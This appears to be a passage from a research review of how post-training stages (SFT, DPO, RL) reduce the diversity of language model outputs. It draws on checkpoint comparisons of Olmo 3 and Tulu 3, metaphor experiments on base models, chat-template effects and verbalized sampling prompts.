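*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* tested some of the same prompts on code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Of these, OpenAI trained only text-davinci-003 with RLHF. The spike at 97 appeared in the supervised model, text-davinci-002, but not in the RLHF model. Across the other random-number prompts, no model was consistently the least varied. The post suggests that RLHF's KL penalty may keep a model closer to its base than ordinary fine-tuning does.

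These were only a handful of prompts with one-token answers. One reader replied that poetry showed the opposite, because text-davinci-002 switched topics and forms easily while text-davinci-003 wrote greeting-card verse whatever the request. The reader added that both observations could be true, since a model can spread its probability over many possible words at each step and still end every story the same way, which a test of single tokens would miss.

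### Disagreement about the stage

Later studies compared the stages more carefully, but their results still differed. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found that RLHF reduced variety compared with SFT, both among answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that variety in story writing dropped most at DPO. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) attributed a similar loss in reasoning to SFT. In their experiments, SFT made a model's first attempt at a problem more likely to be right but reduced the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed.

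*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) reports an overall difference between base and aligned models, but that difference alone does not show which stage of post-training causes it.

*The Alignment Tax* attributes the loss of diversity to DPO. It measures the share of factual questions for which all ten sampled answers fall into a single group at each stage of the model Zephyr's training. This share is 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. Average uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, also falls more during DPO than during SFT. SFT removes 10% of the base model's entropy, and DPO removes another 24%.

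Both measures show the same trend, but the collapse in Zephyr is small. The same count gives 28.5% for the aligned version of Qwen3-14B but only 0.5% for Tulu 3, another open model. However, Zhang and colleagues used their own measure and found a large drop in Tulu 3 at the DPO stage, whereas Fortier and colleagues saw responses converge after SFT.

Karouzos and colleagues object that earlier work doesn't separate the effects of the training method from those of the training data. DPO may seem to reduce variety in one model but not in another because the models were trained on different examples, or because SFT had left different amounts of variety for DPO to remove.

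### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

To test this, Karouzos and colleagues used 13 checkpoints, or saved copies, of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Seven were the base model, the Think model after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning (RL), and the Instruct model after the same three stages. The other six were "RL-Zero" models, which the developers made by running RL directly on the base model.

Each checkpoint did 15 tasks, including summarising news, solving maths problems, answering contested questions and writing stories. Most tasks had 500 prompts. The models answered each prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6. The researchers deleted the Think models' reasoning before comparing the answers.

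In the Think line, average semantic diversity fell by 62% of the base model's level at SFT and by another 4% at DPO, then rose by 4% during RL. In the Instruct line, it fell by 38% at SFT, 23% at DPO and 5% during RL. The table shows the diversity remaining after each stage. The figures for stories come from dividing the published scores.

| Share of the base model's semantic diversity | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
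|---|---|---|---|
| Think, average of 15 tasks | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct, average of 15 tasks | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Think, stories | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Instruct, stories | 51% | 42% | 37% |

The Think and Instruct models both go through SFT, DPO and RL in that order, but the average drop in diversity at DPO is about six times as large in Instruct as in Think. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the stage at which diversity collapses depends on the training data as well as the method. They particularly suspect the narrow range of the Think model's SFT examples.

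The Instruct line started from the Think model after SFT, when average diversity had already fallen to 38% of the base model's level. Training on the broader examples raised it to 62%, and it later fell to 34%. On the median task, the broader examples restored 40% of the diversity that the earlier SFT had removed.

This recovery shows that SFT data can raise diversity as well as lower it. It isn't evidence that the variety had only been suppressed, because the new examples included answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which could have supplied the variety.

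The recovery also varied widely by task. Going by the published scores, it was about 85% for algebra problems and for predicting a program's output, but only 12% for stories. On IFEval and on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, the Instruct model after SFT was even less varied than the Think model it started from. So the large average drop at DPO in the Instruct line comes mostly from tasks where the broader examples had restored a lot of diversity. DPO removed 63% of the base model's diversity for predicting program output, 53% for summarising CNN and Daily Mail articles, and 9% for stories.

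### Stories

The only creative writing task was WritingPrompts, in which each prompt gives a premise for a story. In the Think line, diversity fell by 56% at SFT, 6% at DPO and 1% at RL. In the Instruct line, it fell by 49%, 9% and 4% at the same stages. SFT thus accounts for nearly nine tenths of the total loss in Think and almost four fifths in Instruct. The Vendi score also fell most at SFT, from 6.9 effective kinds of story in the base model to 2.9 in Think and 3.2 in Instruct. Both finished models scored 2.6.

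Most of the measured improvement in quality also came by the end of SFT. At that stage, the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the Think model's stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons and the Instruct model's in 93%. Both finished models won 97%. These win rates don't establish how much DPO improved quality, because a model that already beats the base model nearly every time has little room to score higher, and the study doesn't directly compare stories from before and after DPO.

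The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average and nearly all of it on stories. But the judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, so training on checkable tasks seems to have changed story writing very little. The result therefore doesn't show that RL with a reward for good stories would preserve variety.

The temperature might have exaggerated the drop, because 0.6 is lower than the setting recommended for the base model. Karouzos and colleagues checked this by also running the base model at 1.0 with a different cut-off for unlikely tokens. Its story diversity was 0.588 with those settings and 0.540 with the shared ones. Using the higher score would make the drop slightly larger. The check doesn't show how much more varied the aligned models would have been at a higher temperature.

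One measure is more favourable to the aligned models. It uses a classifier to judge whether each sentence in one story implies or contradicts its counterpart in another. Scores above 1 mean that contradictions outweigh implications. The base model scored 1.16, Think 1.12 and Instruct 1.02, and Karouzos and colleagues take this as a sign that the aligned models still write logically distinct stories. This evidence is weak, because if two stories share a plot but one heroine is a sailor and the other a baker, many of their sentences will contradict each other.

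### Blaming SFT or DPO

These numbers suggest that SFT is the main cause of lost variety in Olmo 3's stories. They don't show that preference optimization is harmless in general, partly because DPO always came after SFT and could only remove variety that SFT had left. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once SFT has concentrated a model on a few kinds of answer, the preferred and rejected responses are similar, so DPO does little to push them apart. None of the 13 checkpoints applies DPO directly to the base model, so the comparison doesn't show how much variety DPO removes when it comes first.

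The order of the training stages may explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies. If one developer's SFT examples are varied and another's are not, diversity can drop most at DPO for the first developer and at SFT for the second, even if both use the same DPO method.

Olmo 3 learned from SFT examples generated by QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and several GPT models, all of which had already been through post-training. If preference optimization had narrowed those models, Olmo 3 would learn the narrowness from their answers, and the stage comparison would attribute it to SFT. The same problem came up with text-davinci-002. Separating the two causes would require running SFT on the same instructions with answers written by many different people.

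Olmo 3 isn't a good test of typicality bias in human raters either. Its DPO stage used delta learning, which pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's, and the Instruct line added pairs judged by GPT. A small drop in diversity after DPO on these pairs is weak evidence of what happens when people choose between two jokes.

Karouzos and colleagues also argue, because the two lines end up at similar levels (38% and 34%), that SFT data determines when and how sharply diversity falls but not the level it finally reaches, and that raising this level probably requires a different training objective. The argument would be stronger if the lines were independent, but both include the Think model's SFT, take their DPO prompts from the same pool, and use the same RL method. With so much shared training, they might converge even if no general lower limit exists.

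They still advise developers who care about diversity to take SFT examples from more models. This advice is reasonable for many tasks, but the 12% recovery on stories suggests it might not help creative writing much.

### Turning off the reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues write that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning that changing how people run the finished model is not enough to fix it. If they are right, most of the missing variety is lost rather than suppressed.

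Their evidence comes from a single change, which was to start each Think model's response with an empty reasoning block so that the model went straight to its answer. This tested whether writing out a chain of thought itself made the answers similar. They report that removing it recovered no diversity on any task, but their own scores for the finished Think model don't fully support this.

| Task | Base: diversity | Think: diversity | Think without reasoning: diversity | Win rate with reasoning | Win rate without |
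|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit post summaries (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
| BBC news summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 | 97% | 93% |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 | 94% | 89% |

The win rates for summaries are against reference summaries, and the others are against the base model.

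On Reddit summaries, removing the reasoning closed 84% of the diversity gap to the base model, but only about 40% by the Vendi score. The summaries also got much worse and won less often than even the base model's (26%), so much of the added variety may be bad writing.

The story result is smaller but more interesting, because quality held up. The stories regained 13% of the mean pairwise distance that post-training had removed, while their win rate fell by only four percentage points. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge this exception and suggest that the reasoning imposes a template on the stories. If so, some of the lost variety was suppressed rather than destroyed. The amount is small, though, since the Vendi score rose only from 2.6 to 2.8, compared with 6.9 for the base model.

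The experiment shows that turning off the reasoning is a poor way to get varied stories, but it doesn't justify the wider conclusion about inference. Karouzos and colleagues did not ask for several different stories in one request, raise the aligned models' temperature or steer their activations. They also describe turning off the reasoning as outside what the models had seen in training, which makes a failure harder to interpret.

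They also argue that the collapse is in the model's weights, but suppression would be in the weights too, because a model's probabilities always depend on both its weights and its prompt. Text-davinci-002's preference for 97 was in its weights, yet a prompt that looked like a Python session still brought out the other numbers.

The format of a prompt may also affect how diverse a model's output is. Karouzos and colleagues cite *The Price of Format* (2025) as finding that chat templates, the fixed markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply, reduce diversity. The subtitle of *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) distinguishes "default collapse" from "the loss of in-context steerability". A checkpoint comparison that gives every model the same plain request measures only default behavior. Two models that are equally repetitive by default could still respond very differently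 to a request for something unusual.

### How much of the variety was worth having

Some researchers think the drop in diversity is mostly an improvement. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) attributes much of it to quality control and information aggregation. Quality control means that an aligned model stops giving irrelevant or useless answers. Information aggregation means that it gives in one response the points that the base model would spread over several. If asked ten times whether a city should ban cars, a base model may argue for the ban in some answers and against it in others, while an aligned model may give both sides every time. A person who reads only one answer then learns more from the aligned model, even though its ten answers are nearly identical.

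This is a good objection for advice and contested questions, and it might account for part of the drop on PRISM, where the Think model kept only 22% of the base model's diversity. It is weaker for creative writing, because a story can't contain four alternative plots the way an essay can contain four arguments. For stories, the objection depends on quality control.

Karouzos and colleagues scored correct responses separately, which allows a direct test of this. On maths problems, 57% to 64% of the drop in diversity remained among correct responses, a share between those for IFEval and HumanEval. The exact shares are uncertain, because the paper's text and appendix disagree on MBPP, a second set of programming problems. The text gives 38% as the share of the drop that was real narrowing, but dividing the averages in the appendix gives 62% to 65%. Structural differences between correct MBPP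 programs fit the higher figure better. On a scale where 0 means identical structure, they fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in the finished Think model.

The method may also understate the narrowing. It counts a problem only if the model solved it at least twice in 16 attempts. The base model does this on fewer problems, presumably the easier ones, where correct answers are likely to resemble each other. This would make the base model's correct answers look less varied than they are on harder problems.

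Diversity among correct answers can be useful. One common technique samples 16 answers to a maths problem and takes the most frequent one. On a set of algebra problems, the Think model without reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on maths were both right about 49% of the time on a single attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and taking the most frequent answer raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for the Think model. The two models differ in other ways, so diversity may not explain the whole difference. The finished Think model with reasoning was already right 93% of the time on grade-school maths, and the technique added only 0.4 points.

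Researchers can also measure diversity only among outputs that meet a minimum quality. Shypula, Li and colleagues did this in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) and, according to Karouzos and colleagues, found that preference-tuned models have more diversity among high-quality outputs. This result is compatible with mode collapse, because a model can score higher on this measure by producing more acceptable outputs, even if those outputs are no more varied.

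Suppose a base model writes 16 completely different stories, three of them good, while an aligned model writes 16 good stories that share three plots. Someone who reads all 16 finds three different good stories either way, although the base model's diversity score is far higher. With 160 drafts, the base model might provide 30 different good stories, while the aligned model might still provide three plots. The value of the missing variety therefore depends partly on how many drafts someone is willing to read. Most people using a chat assistant want very few, but a novelist or a company generating training data might want thousands.

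The low n-gram score of the Olmo 3 base model's stories means that they repeat many phrases, which may be what was wrong with many of them. Much of that repetition is probably inside individual stories, because the 16 stories for a prompt differ widely in meaning. Base models often fall into loops. For example, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* describes davinci repeating the same three or four sentences. Two stories that loop on different sentences would still count as diverse.

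Response length further complicates these comparisons. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, point out that aligned models tend to write longer responses, and that representing a long text with a single embedding can hide differences between texts. They measured uncertainty over the whole response, including where it ends, and found that fine-tuning generally reduced it. In base models, longer responses tended to be more predictable per token. Fine-tuning usually shifted the relationship between length and uncertainty in the positive direction, so longer responses were less likely to be padding.

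Cheng and colleagues also found that uncertainty per token correlated with semantic diversity nearly three times as strongly after fine-tuning as before. They conclude that fine-tuning reorganises a model's uncertainty instead of simply reducing it. But a stronger correlation doesn't mean more diversity. Even if a fine-tuned model's remaining uncertainty mostly produces differences in meaning, there could be too little of it for the model to write many different stories.

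Karouzos and colleagues argue that length does not explain their results, because tasks with similar average lengths have very different diversity scores. Those averages combine all 13 models, so they can't show whether the aligned models' stories look more alike because they are longer than the base model's. Comparing stories of equal length from the aligned and base models would test this.

### Safety training

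Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests and avoid offensive content, which could make jokes and stories tamer. The comparisons here cannot isolate this effect, because none of the public pipelines has checkpoints from just before and just after safety training. Olmo 3 has separate checkpoints for SFT, DPO and RL, but each stage has several purposes. The Zephyr and Tulu 3 comparisons have the same limitation.

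*The Alignment Tax* cites earlier work in which preference-tuned models concentrated their probability on "safe" responses. It also cites audits of commercial chatbots whose moderation filters repeatedly produced the same refusals. Such a filter can make a service repetitive without changing the model's weights, which is another reason to prefer open models for these comparisons. To measure the effect of safety training on creative writing, a developer would have to train the same model twice, with and without the safety examples, and compare the stories.

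## Experiments on base models: whether the narrowness was there before

A drop in diversity at SFT could mean that the training examples removed variety the model had, or that they taught it to answer requests it would have answered narrowly from the start. Comparing checkpoints can't settle this, because SFT teaches a model how to answer and shows it particular answers at the same time. Fortier and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by fine-tuning a base model on examples they had chosen themselves, and by getting base models to answer like assistants without any fine-tuning.

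### How similar the answers are after SFT

They first ran their own comparison of training stages, using 100 open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor involving time". After each stage, they sampled 50 responses per request from two sizes of Tulu 3 and two of Olmo 3. The scores are mean cosine similarities, so a higher score means more similar responses.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
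|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that responses have already converged before preference optimization begins and that later stages add only a little. That is fair for Olmo 3, but it understates the effect of DPO in Tulu 3. The mean pairwise distance (one minus the similarity) between the 8B model's responses fell from 0.294 to 0.198 at DPO, a loss of a third of the diversity that remained after SFT. The 70B model lost about the same share. These results partly support Zhang and colleagues' finding of a large drop at DPO in Tulu 3.

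The table omits base models because they need special prompts to answer requests. Without a base model for comparison, a similarity of 0.79 after SFT is hard to interpret. Fifty answers to one request share a subject and often a format, so their embeddings would be fairly close even if the ideas varied. The ranking of the requests is more informative. Later training made responses more alike, but the requests with the most uniform answers after SFT were nearly the same ones after DPO and RL, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99.

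Model size can also change which training stage narrows the output most. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step (the exponential of the average entropy per token). When OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, wrote stories, SFT cut the branching factor by 42% and DPO by 21% in the 7B model, compared with 15% and 26% in the 13B model.

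### What a thousand examples can teach

For the fine-tuning experiments, Fortier and colleagues trained the base model of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 examples from LIMA, a small collection of instructions and answers that includes no requests for metaphors, and on 30 metaphors written with the chatbot Claude. All 30 had the form "[topic] is a [image]". None dealt with the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images that the researchers were watching for, so the examples could teach the format of an answer but not its content.

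The fine-tuned model then wrote 100 metaphors on each topic. Time was most often a river, nostalgia a photograph, doubt a shadow, language a map and hope a compass. On average, the most common image appeared in 39% of the metaphors for its topic. Since the training set contained none of these images, the model presumably learned to favour them in pre-training. With a second format, "Like [image], [topic] is...", the model produced similar images but repeated them somewhat less often.

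To test whether SFT could change the favourites, the researchers added one metaphor per topic in separate runs, as the answer to the exact request they later used for testing. When the added metaphor used the model's favourite image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the new metaphors, depending on the topic, and its average share rose from 39% to 69%. When the added metaphor used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%.

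A third kind of run used food images. One training example began "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". By the chosen checkpoint, after 14 passes through the data, the model had been trained on this example 14 times as an answer to the same request. None of the food images became common, and 48% of the metaphors still compared time to a river.

Fortier and colleagues infer that SFT can amplify convergence but cannot introduce it, though their next experiment suggests that this claim is too strong. They repeated the sandwich metaphor within the training set, and with five to seven copies the model learned to use it. They regard even one copy as a generous test, because aligned models converge on many requests that never occur in their training data. But seven copies are less than 1% of this small training set. Olmo 3 was trained on millions of SFT examples, and a stock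 image could easily occur among them more than seven times. A better reading is that SFT needs less repetition to strengthen an existing tendency than to create a new one.

The experiment also identifies the images the model "already" favoured by testing it after fine-tuning on the 980 examples, rather than by testing the base model. For time, the sixth image was a thief. Llama's base model produces this image readily, as the next experiment shows, yet one example of it had little effect on the fine-tuned model. So familiarity from pre-training doesn't seem to be enough for one example to make the model favour an image.

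These runs used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights without changing the original ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment with full fine-tuning, the model again used the food images in 0% of its metaphors, but the stock images became less common. The photograph fell from 79% of nostalgia metaphors to 32%, the river from 57% to 39% and the map from 31% to 18%. The most common images for doubt and hope each fell by four percentage points. One strange example per topic apparently made the model less repetitive, even though it never copied the example.

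Fortier and colleagues count this as a failure to introduce new images, and suggest that more diverse SFT data might not be a direct remedy. The falling percentages point mildly the other way. With only five topics, and no repeated runs to show how much such percentages vary by chance, they aren't strong evidence for either view. (Retraining experiments, covered later, test more directly whether fine-tuning can raise diversity.)

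### Getting a base model to answer like an assistant

The most direct test of the inheritance view uses no fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues gave three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B) the start of a metaphor to complete, with one of three lead-ins:

- a plain one, "Here is a metaphor about time: time is";
- a list of three well-known metaphors, such as life as a journey, followed by "time is";
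- the plain one with "Sure! Happy to help." in front of it.

With the plain lead-in, the images for time ranged from a rubber band to a worm, though the models still somewhat favoured stock images. The three example metaphors made the completions more alike, and the assistant's opening made them most alike in all three models. The table gives the most common image under the assistant's opening, with its share of 100 completions. The last column gives the most common image from the Llama model after format-only fine-tuning.

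| Topic | Llama 3.1 base | Olmo 3 base | Qwen3 base | Llama 3.1 fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% | river |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% | photograph |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% | shadow |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% | map |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% | compass |

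This is good evidence that a few words can make a base model much more repetitive. But the 87% for Llama's river is the highest of the 15 results, and the median is 34%. It's hard to know whether 34% is unusually narrow, because the study didn't include a comparison with people. If 100 people had to finish "hope is a" on the spot, quite a few would probably write something about light.

The plain lead-in also produced less useful variety. One completion for nostalgia was "a form of schizophrenia", and many others didn't name an image, so the program that extracted the images often failed to find one. Fortier and colleagues treat this messiness as part of the diversity. A writer looking for a metaphor would discard some of it, so comparing the two lead-ins probably exaggerates how much usable variety the assistant lead-in removes.

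Changing the three example metaphors gives a cleaner comparison, because the completions then follow one format. With common examples (a rollercoaster, a drug and a storm), 82% of the metaphors for time were rivers and 17% were thieves. With less conventional examples (a library, a garden and a kettle), 27% were rivers and 71% were spread over 26 images other than rivers and thieves. When one example was common, one less common and one odd, 64% were rivers. Nature-themed examples shifted the images used for other topics towards mist, seeds and fog.

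Yang and colleagues found something similar with a different measure. Alignment reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of some responses. They suspected that opening words such as "Sure" account for much of the reduction. To test this, they had the base Llama 3 70B generate text. Whenever it gave no next token a high probability, the much smaller aligned Llama 3 8B supplied one word. Most of the supplied words came near the beginning, and the branching factor then dropped quickly.

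Some of that drop may come from the procedure, since the helper intervened where the base model was undecided. The test also used general instructions and exam questions instead of stories, and a small branching factor doesn't necessarily mean few ideas. Still, the result supports the view that base models can already write in a narrow, assistant-like way and that alignment makes them start out that way.

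### Which distribution counts as the original

The gap between 82% rivers and 27% shows how strongly a base model's diversity depends on its prompt.

One way to picture this is to treat the base model as a mixture of many kinds of document. Its probability for a metaphor $y$ on a given topic is then

$$P(y \mid \text{topic}) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid \text{topic})\, P(y \mid c, \text{topic})$$

where $c$ is a kind of document, such as a poetry magazine, a school worksheet or a reply from a chatbot. Post-training can narrow the result in two ways. It can raise the probability of the chatbot reply until the other documents hardly matter, or it can change which metaphors the model writes within a chatbot reply. In the first case, the poetry-magazine metaphors may still be in the aligned model, and a prompt that makes the text look like a poetry magazine might bring them out. By the definition used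 here, they would be suppressed. In the second case, such a prompt might still work, but nothing in the experiments on base models gives a reason to expect it.

Suppose an aligned Llama compared time to a river in 85% of its answers. It would have lost no variety compared with the base model prompted with "Sure! Happy to help.", but most of its variety compared with the base model prompted with the library, garden and kettle examples. The choice of base-model prompt also affects the share of variety that a new prompt or sampling method appears to recover in the aligned model.

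The right comparison depends on the question. To find out how post-training changed a model's answers, researchers should have the base model write answers too, because the formula for preference optimization compares the two models on the same prompt. But a novelist who wants unusual metaphors should compare the post-trained model with the most varied text of usable quality that the base model can write with any prompt, even if the base model was also dull when it imitated an assistant.

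Fortier and colleagues conclude, more pessimistically, that post-training fixes alone may not be enough because the convergence comes from pre-training. But their own results with unconventional examples suggest that the pre-trained model can write varied metaphors when the context calls for them, an ability that post-training could build on.

The favourite images are another difficulty for the inheritance view. If SFT only revealed what the base model already preferred, the favourites should stay the same. In Llama, they stayed the same for time and doubt but changed for nostalgia, language and hope. The Olmo 3 7B base model described time as a thief in 85% of its metaphors, but the examples the study prints from later checkpoints all use a river. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model has several favourites for each topic and that different prompts or training data bring out different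 ones. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any familiar image could count as one of the base model's favourites. A stronger version would have to predict which favourite will appear. In a preliminary check, an image's frequency in the pre-training data was not enough to predict this.

Concentration also changed in both directions. In Llama, the leading image for time fell from 87% in the base model with the assistant's opening to 57% after full fine-tuning on the format, and the leading image for doubt fell from 51% to 20%. For nostalgia, it rose from 30% to 79%. The prompts differed, so these figures don't measure the effect of SFT exactly, but they don't fit a simple account in which SFT only reveals and amplifies existing concentration.

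These results all come from one-sentence metaphors on five topics. Metaphors suit the experiment because the image is easy to identify and count. But story premises often lack the kind of obvious stock answer that a metaphor about time has, so the narrowing in stories could have a different origin.

### Assistant text in the pre-training data

Even if the narrowness comes from pre-training, its source may be text written by earlier aligned models, which may also have narrowed Olmo 3's SFT examples. A base model trained on chatbot answers could learn to follow "Sure! Happy to help." with a river because the chatbots' answers did.

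For Olmo 3, this is a serious possibility. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report on the model, the second, smaller pre-training mixture included about 1.1% SFT data from Tulu 3, 5% Flan (an older instruction dataset), and about 8% reasoning traces, most of them from other models. The developers included the instruction data "to prime models for instruction-tuning". They removed the special chat markers and separated the messages with blank lines, but kept the answers. So Olmo 3's base model has already learned from the kind of data that post-training uses, even though it has had no separate post-training stage.

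Qwen3 probably has the same problem on a larger scale. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers used their previous generation of models to write trillions of the 36 trillion pre-training tokens, including instructions and question-and-answer text. Fortier and colleagues noticed that Qwen3 needed less prompting than the other two models to converge, and they suggest this kind of text as a possible reason.

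Llama 3.1 is a less clear case. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a final phase of pre-training that added high-quality data and excluded the training sets of common benchmarks. Excluding those sets wouldn't remove chatbot answers that people had posted online. *GroverGPT* (2025), a paper on a quantum-computing model built from Llama, states that Llama 3's pre-training data contain knowledge up to 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for at least a month.

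None of this refutes the inheritance view. People compared time to a river long before chatbots, and forum users also opened replies with "happy to help". But Fortier and colleagues go further, suggesting that convergence may follow naturally from the way language models learn, and the source of the text matters for that claim. Repeating the three lead-ins on a base model trained only on data from before late 2022 would be an easy and useful test.

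### Taking the chat template away

If an assistant's opening narrows a base model's output, removing the signs of an assistant might make an aligned model's output more varied. *The Price of Format* tests this by comparing requests in the full chat template with the bare instruction in five instruction-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model's weights and the temperature of 1.0 were the same in both conditions.

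The bare instruction gave more diverse output than the template in 41 of 45 comparisons across nine tasks. For stories from WritingPrompts, the mean pairwise distance was 18% to 37% higher, depending on the model. For ROCStories, a set of short everyday stories, the distance was 1.4 to 2.2 times as high. In one example with 1,024 requests for a random news item, the template produced almost entirely science news, while the bare instruction also produced news about sports, health and politics.

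The researchers then replaced the template's special markers with meaningless ones in the same layout, which increased diversity only a little. Plain "user:" and "assistant:" labels increased it more, but the bare instruction still clearly produced the most diverse outputs. So the layout of a conversation can trigger the effect, as well as the special markers that the models saw in training. This fits the results with "Sure! Happy to help."

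Asking for creativity within the template was a poor substitute for using the bare instruction. In one Llama model, it closed only 9% of the gap between the two on WritingPrompts.

Moving a model away from chat doesn't always increase the variety of its answers, and can reduce it. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked models for one-word answers, such as the name of a tree. The models' answers became more alike when they replied in JSON, a data format for software. In 28 of 31 categories, the most common answer in chat was also the most common in JSON.

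The bare instruction contains no ideas for stories, and the weights don't change, so by the definitions used here at least part of the extra variety was suppressed, if the stories are good enough to use. That is uncertain, because the study has no separate quality scores for the stories, and without the template a model may not treat the instruction as a request. In the researchers' own fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B model, removing the template lowered accuracy on grade-school maths from 39% to 24% and on IFEval from 31% to 16%, but raised the score on programming problems from 16% to 30%. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests, a reward model gave higher scores to the answers written with the template.

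A further experiment suggests that the quality problem comes partly from the mismatch between training and use. Leaving the template out of fine-tuning as well produced a model that did better on AlpacaEval than the one with the template. This model kept 80% of the diversity gained by using a bare instruction on WritingPrompts but only 31% on ROCStories, so the study's claim that the two approaches are about equally diverse holds only for some tasks.

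These results don't conflict with those of Karouzos and colleagues, who removed the reasoning, not the chat template. But *The Price of Format* doesn't show what share of the original variety returns, because it has no diversity scores for the corresponding base models.

One of the five models, Tulu 3 8B, had been through SFT but not preference optimization. With the chat template, its stories were the most diverse of the five, and removing the template increased their diversity the least proportionally. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to measure the added effect of preference optimization. But Tulu's stories still became more diverse without the template, which means that SFT alone can make a model write less diversely in the chat format.

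## Prompting experiments: verbalized sampling and requests for several answers

Most people who use a chat assistant can't remove the chat template, the formatting around a request, because the developer's software adds it. But they can change the request itself, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this is enough to bring back much of the variety that post-training seems to remove.

### Ways of asking

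They compared several ways to collect 30 responses to the same prompt. For coffee jokes, the main ones look roughly like this:

| Method | Request | How to collect 30 jokes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | "Tell me a joke about coffee." | 30 separate conversations |
| Repeated turns | "Tell me a joke about coffee." Then "Tell me another one," and so on. | One conversation with 30 turns |
| List prompting | "Tell me five jokes about coffee." | Six separate conversations |
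| Verbalized sampling (VS) | "Tell me five jokes about coffee, and give the probability of each." | Six separate conversations |

The full verbalized sampling (VS) prompt also tells the model to sample at random, either from the whole distribution or only from responses with a probability below 0.10. In one variant the model reasons before it answers, and in another the user asks for five more responses in the same conversation. The lists are short because quality drops when a model has to write many responses at once.

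With direct prompting, the model writes each joke without the others in its context. With the other methods, its earlier jokes are in the context, so it can avoid repeating them.

### Why a different request might help

According to Zhang and colleagues, a collapsed model answers every prompt with the response that was most likely under the base model. A request for one joke gets the most typical joke. A request for five gets the most typical list, which contains five different jokes. A request for jokes with probabilities gets the most typical description of a distribution, which they expect to resemble the one the base model learned in pre-training.

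Their appendix tries to prove this for an extreme case, in which the aligned model has exactly one possible completion for every prompt. A list request then always returns the same $k$ jokes, and someone who picks one of them at random gets each joke with probability $1/k$. A VS request always returns the same jokes $y_1, \dots, y_k$ with the same stated probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$. Someone who picks according to those probabilities gets

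$$P(y_i) = p_i$$

If the list contains every possible joke, and every $p_i$ equals the base model's probability for that joke, this procedure reproduces the base model's distribution exactly. If each stated probability is off by at most $\varepsilon$, each resulting probability is also off by at most $\varepsilon$. A list without probabilities can't reproduce the distribution, because it doesn't indicate which jokes are more common.

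The algebra is right, but it shows only that the correct list with the correct probabilities would be sufficient. It gives no reason to think that an aligned model would write such a list, and the accuracy of the probabilities a model states has to be tested separately. The list would also have to contain every possible joke, since a list of five gives all other jokes a probability of zero.

The proof also fits poorly with the creative-writing experiments. If a model had only one completion per prompt, six VS requests would return the same five jokes six times. The experiments also keep all five responses from each list instead of picking one according to its stated probability. The probabilities therefore don't affect the diversity score, and the proof is no reason to expect VS to beat a plain list. If VS does better, the longer request must change the jokes, perhaps because it tells the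 model to sample at random.

### Poems, stories and jokes

Zhang and colleagues used 100 poem openings, 100 story openings and 100 joke topics, such as "an octopus", as prompts. They tested models current in 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the table, diversity is the mean pairwise distance multiplied by 100, and quality is a score from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All figures are averages over the models.

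| Method | Poems: diversity | Stories: diversity | Jokes: diversity | Poems: quality | Stories: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 | 61.9 | 59.3 |
| Repeated turns | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 | 63.0 | 60.3 |
| List prompting | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 | 61.2 | 56.9 |
| VS | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 | 61.0 | 56.5 |
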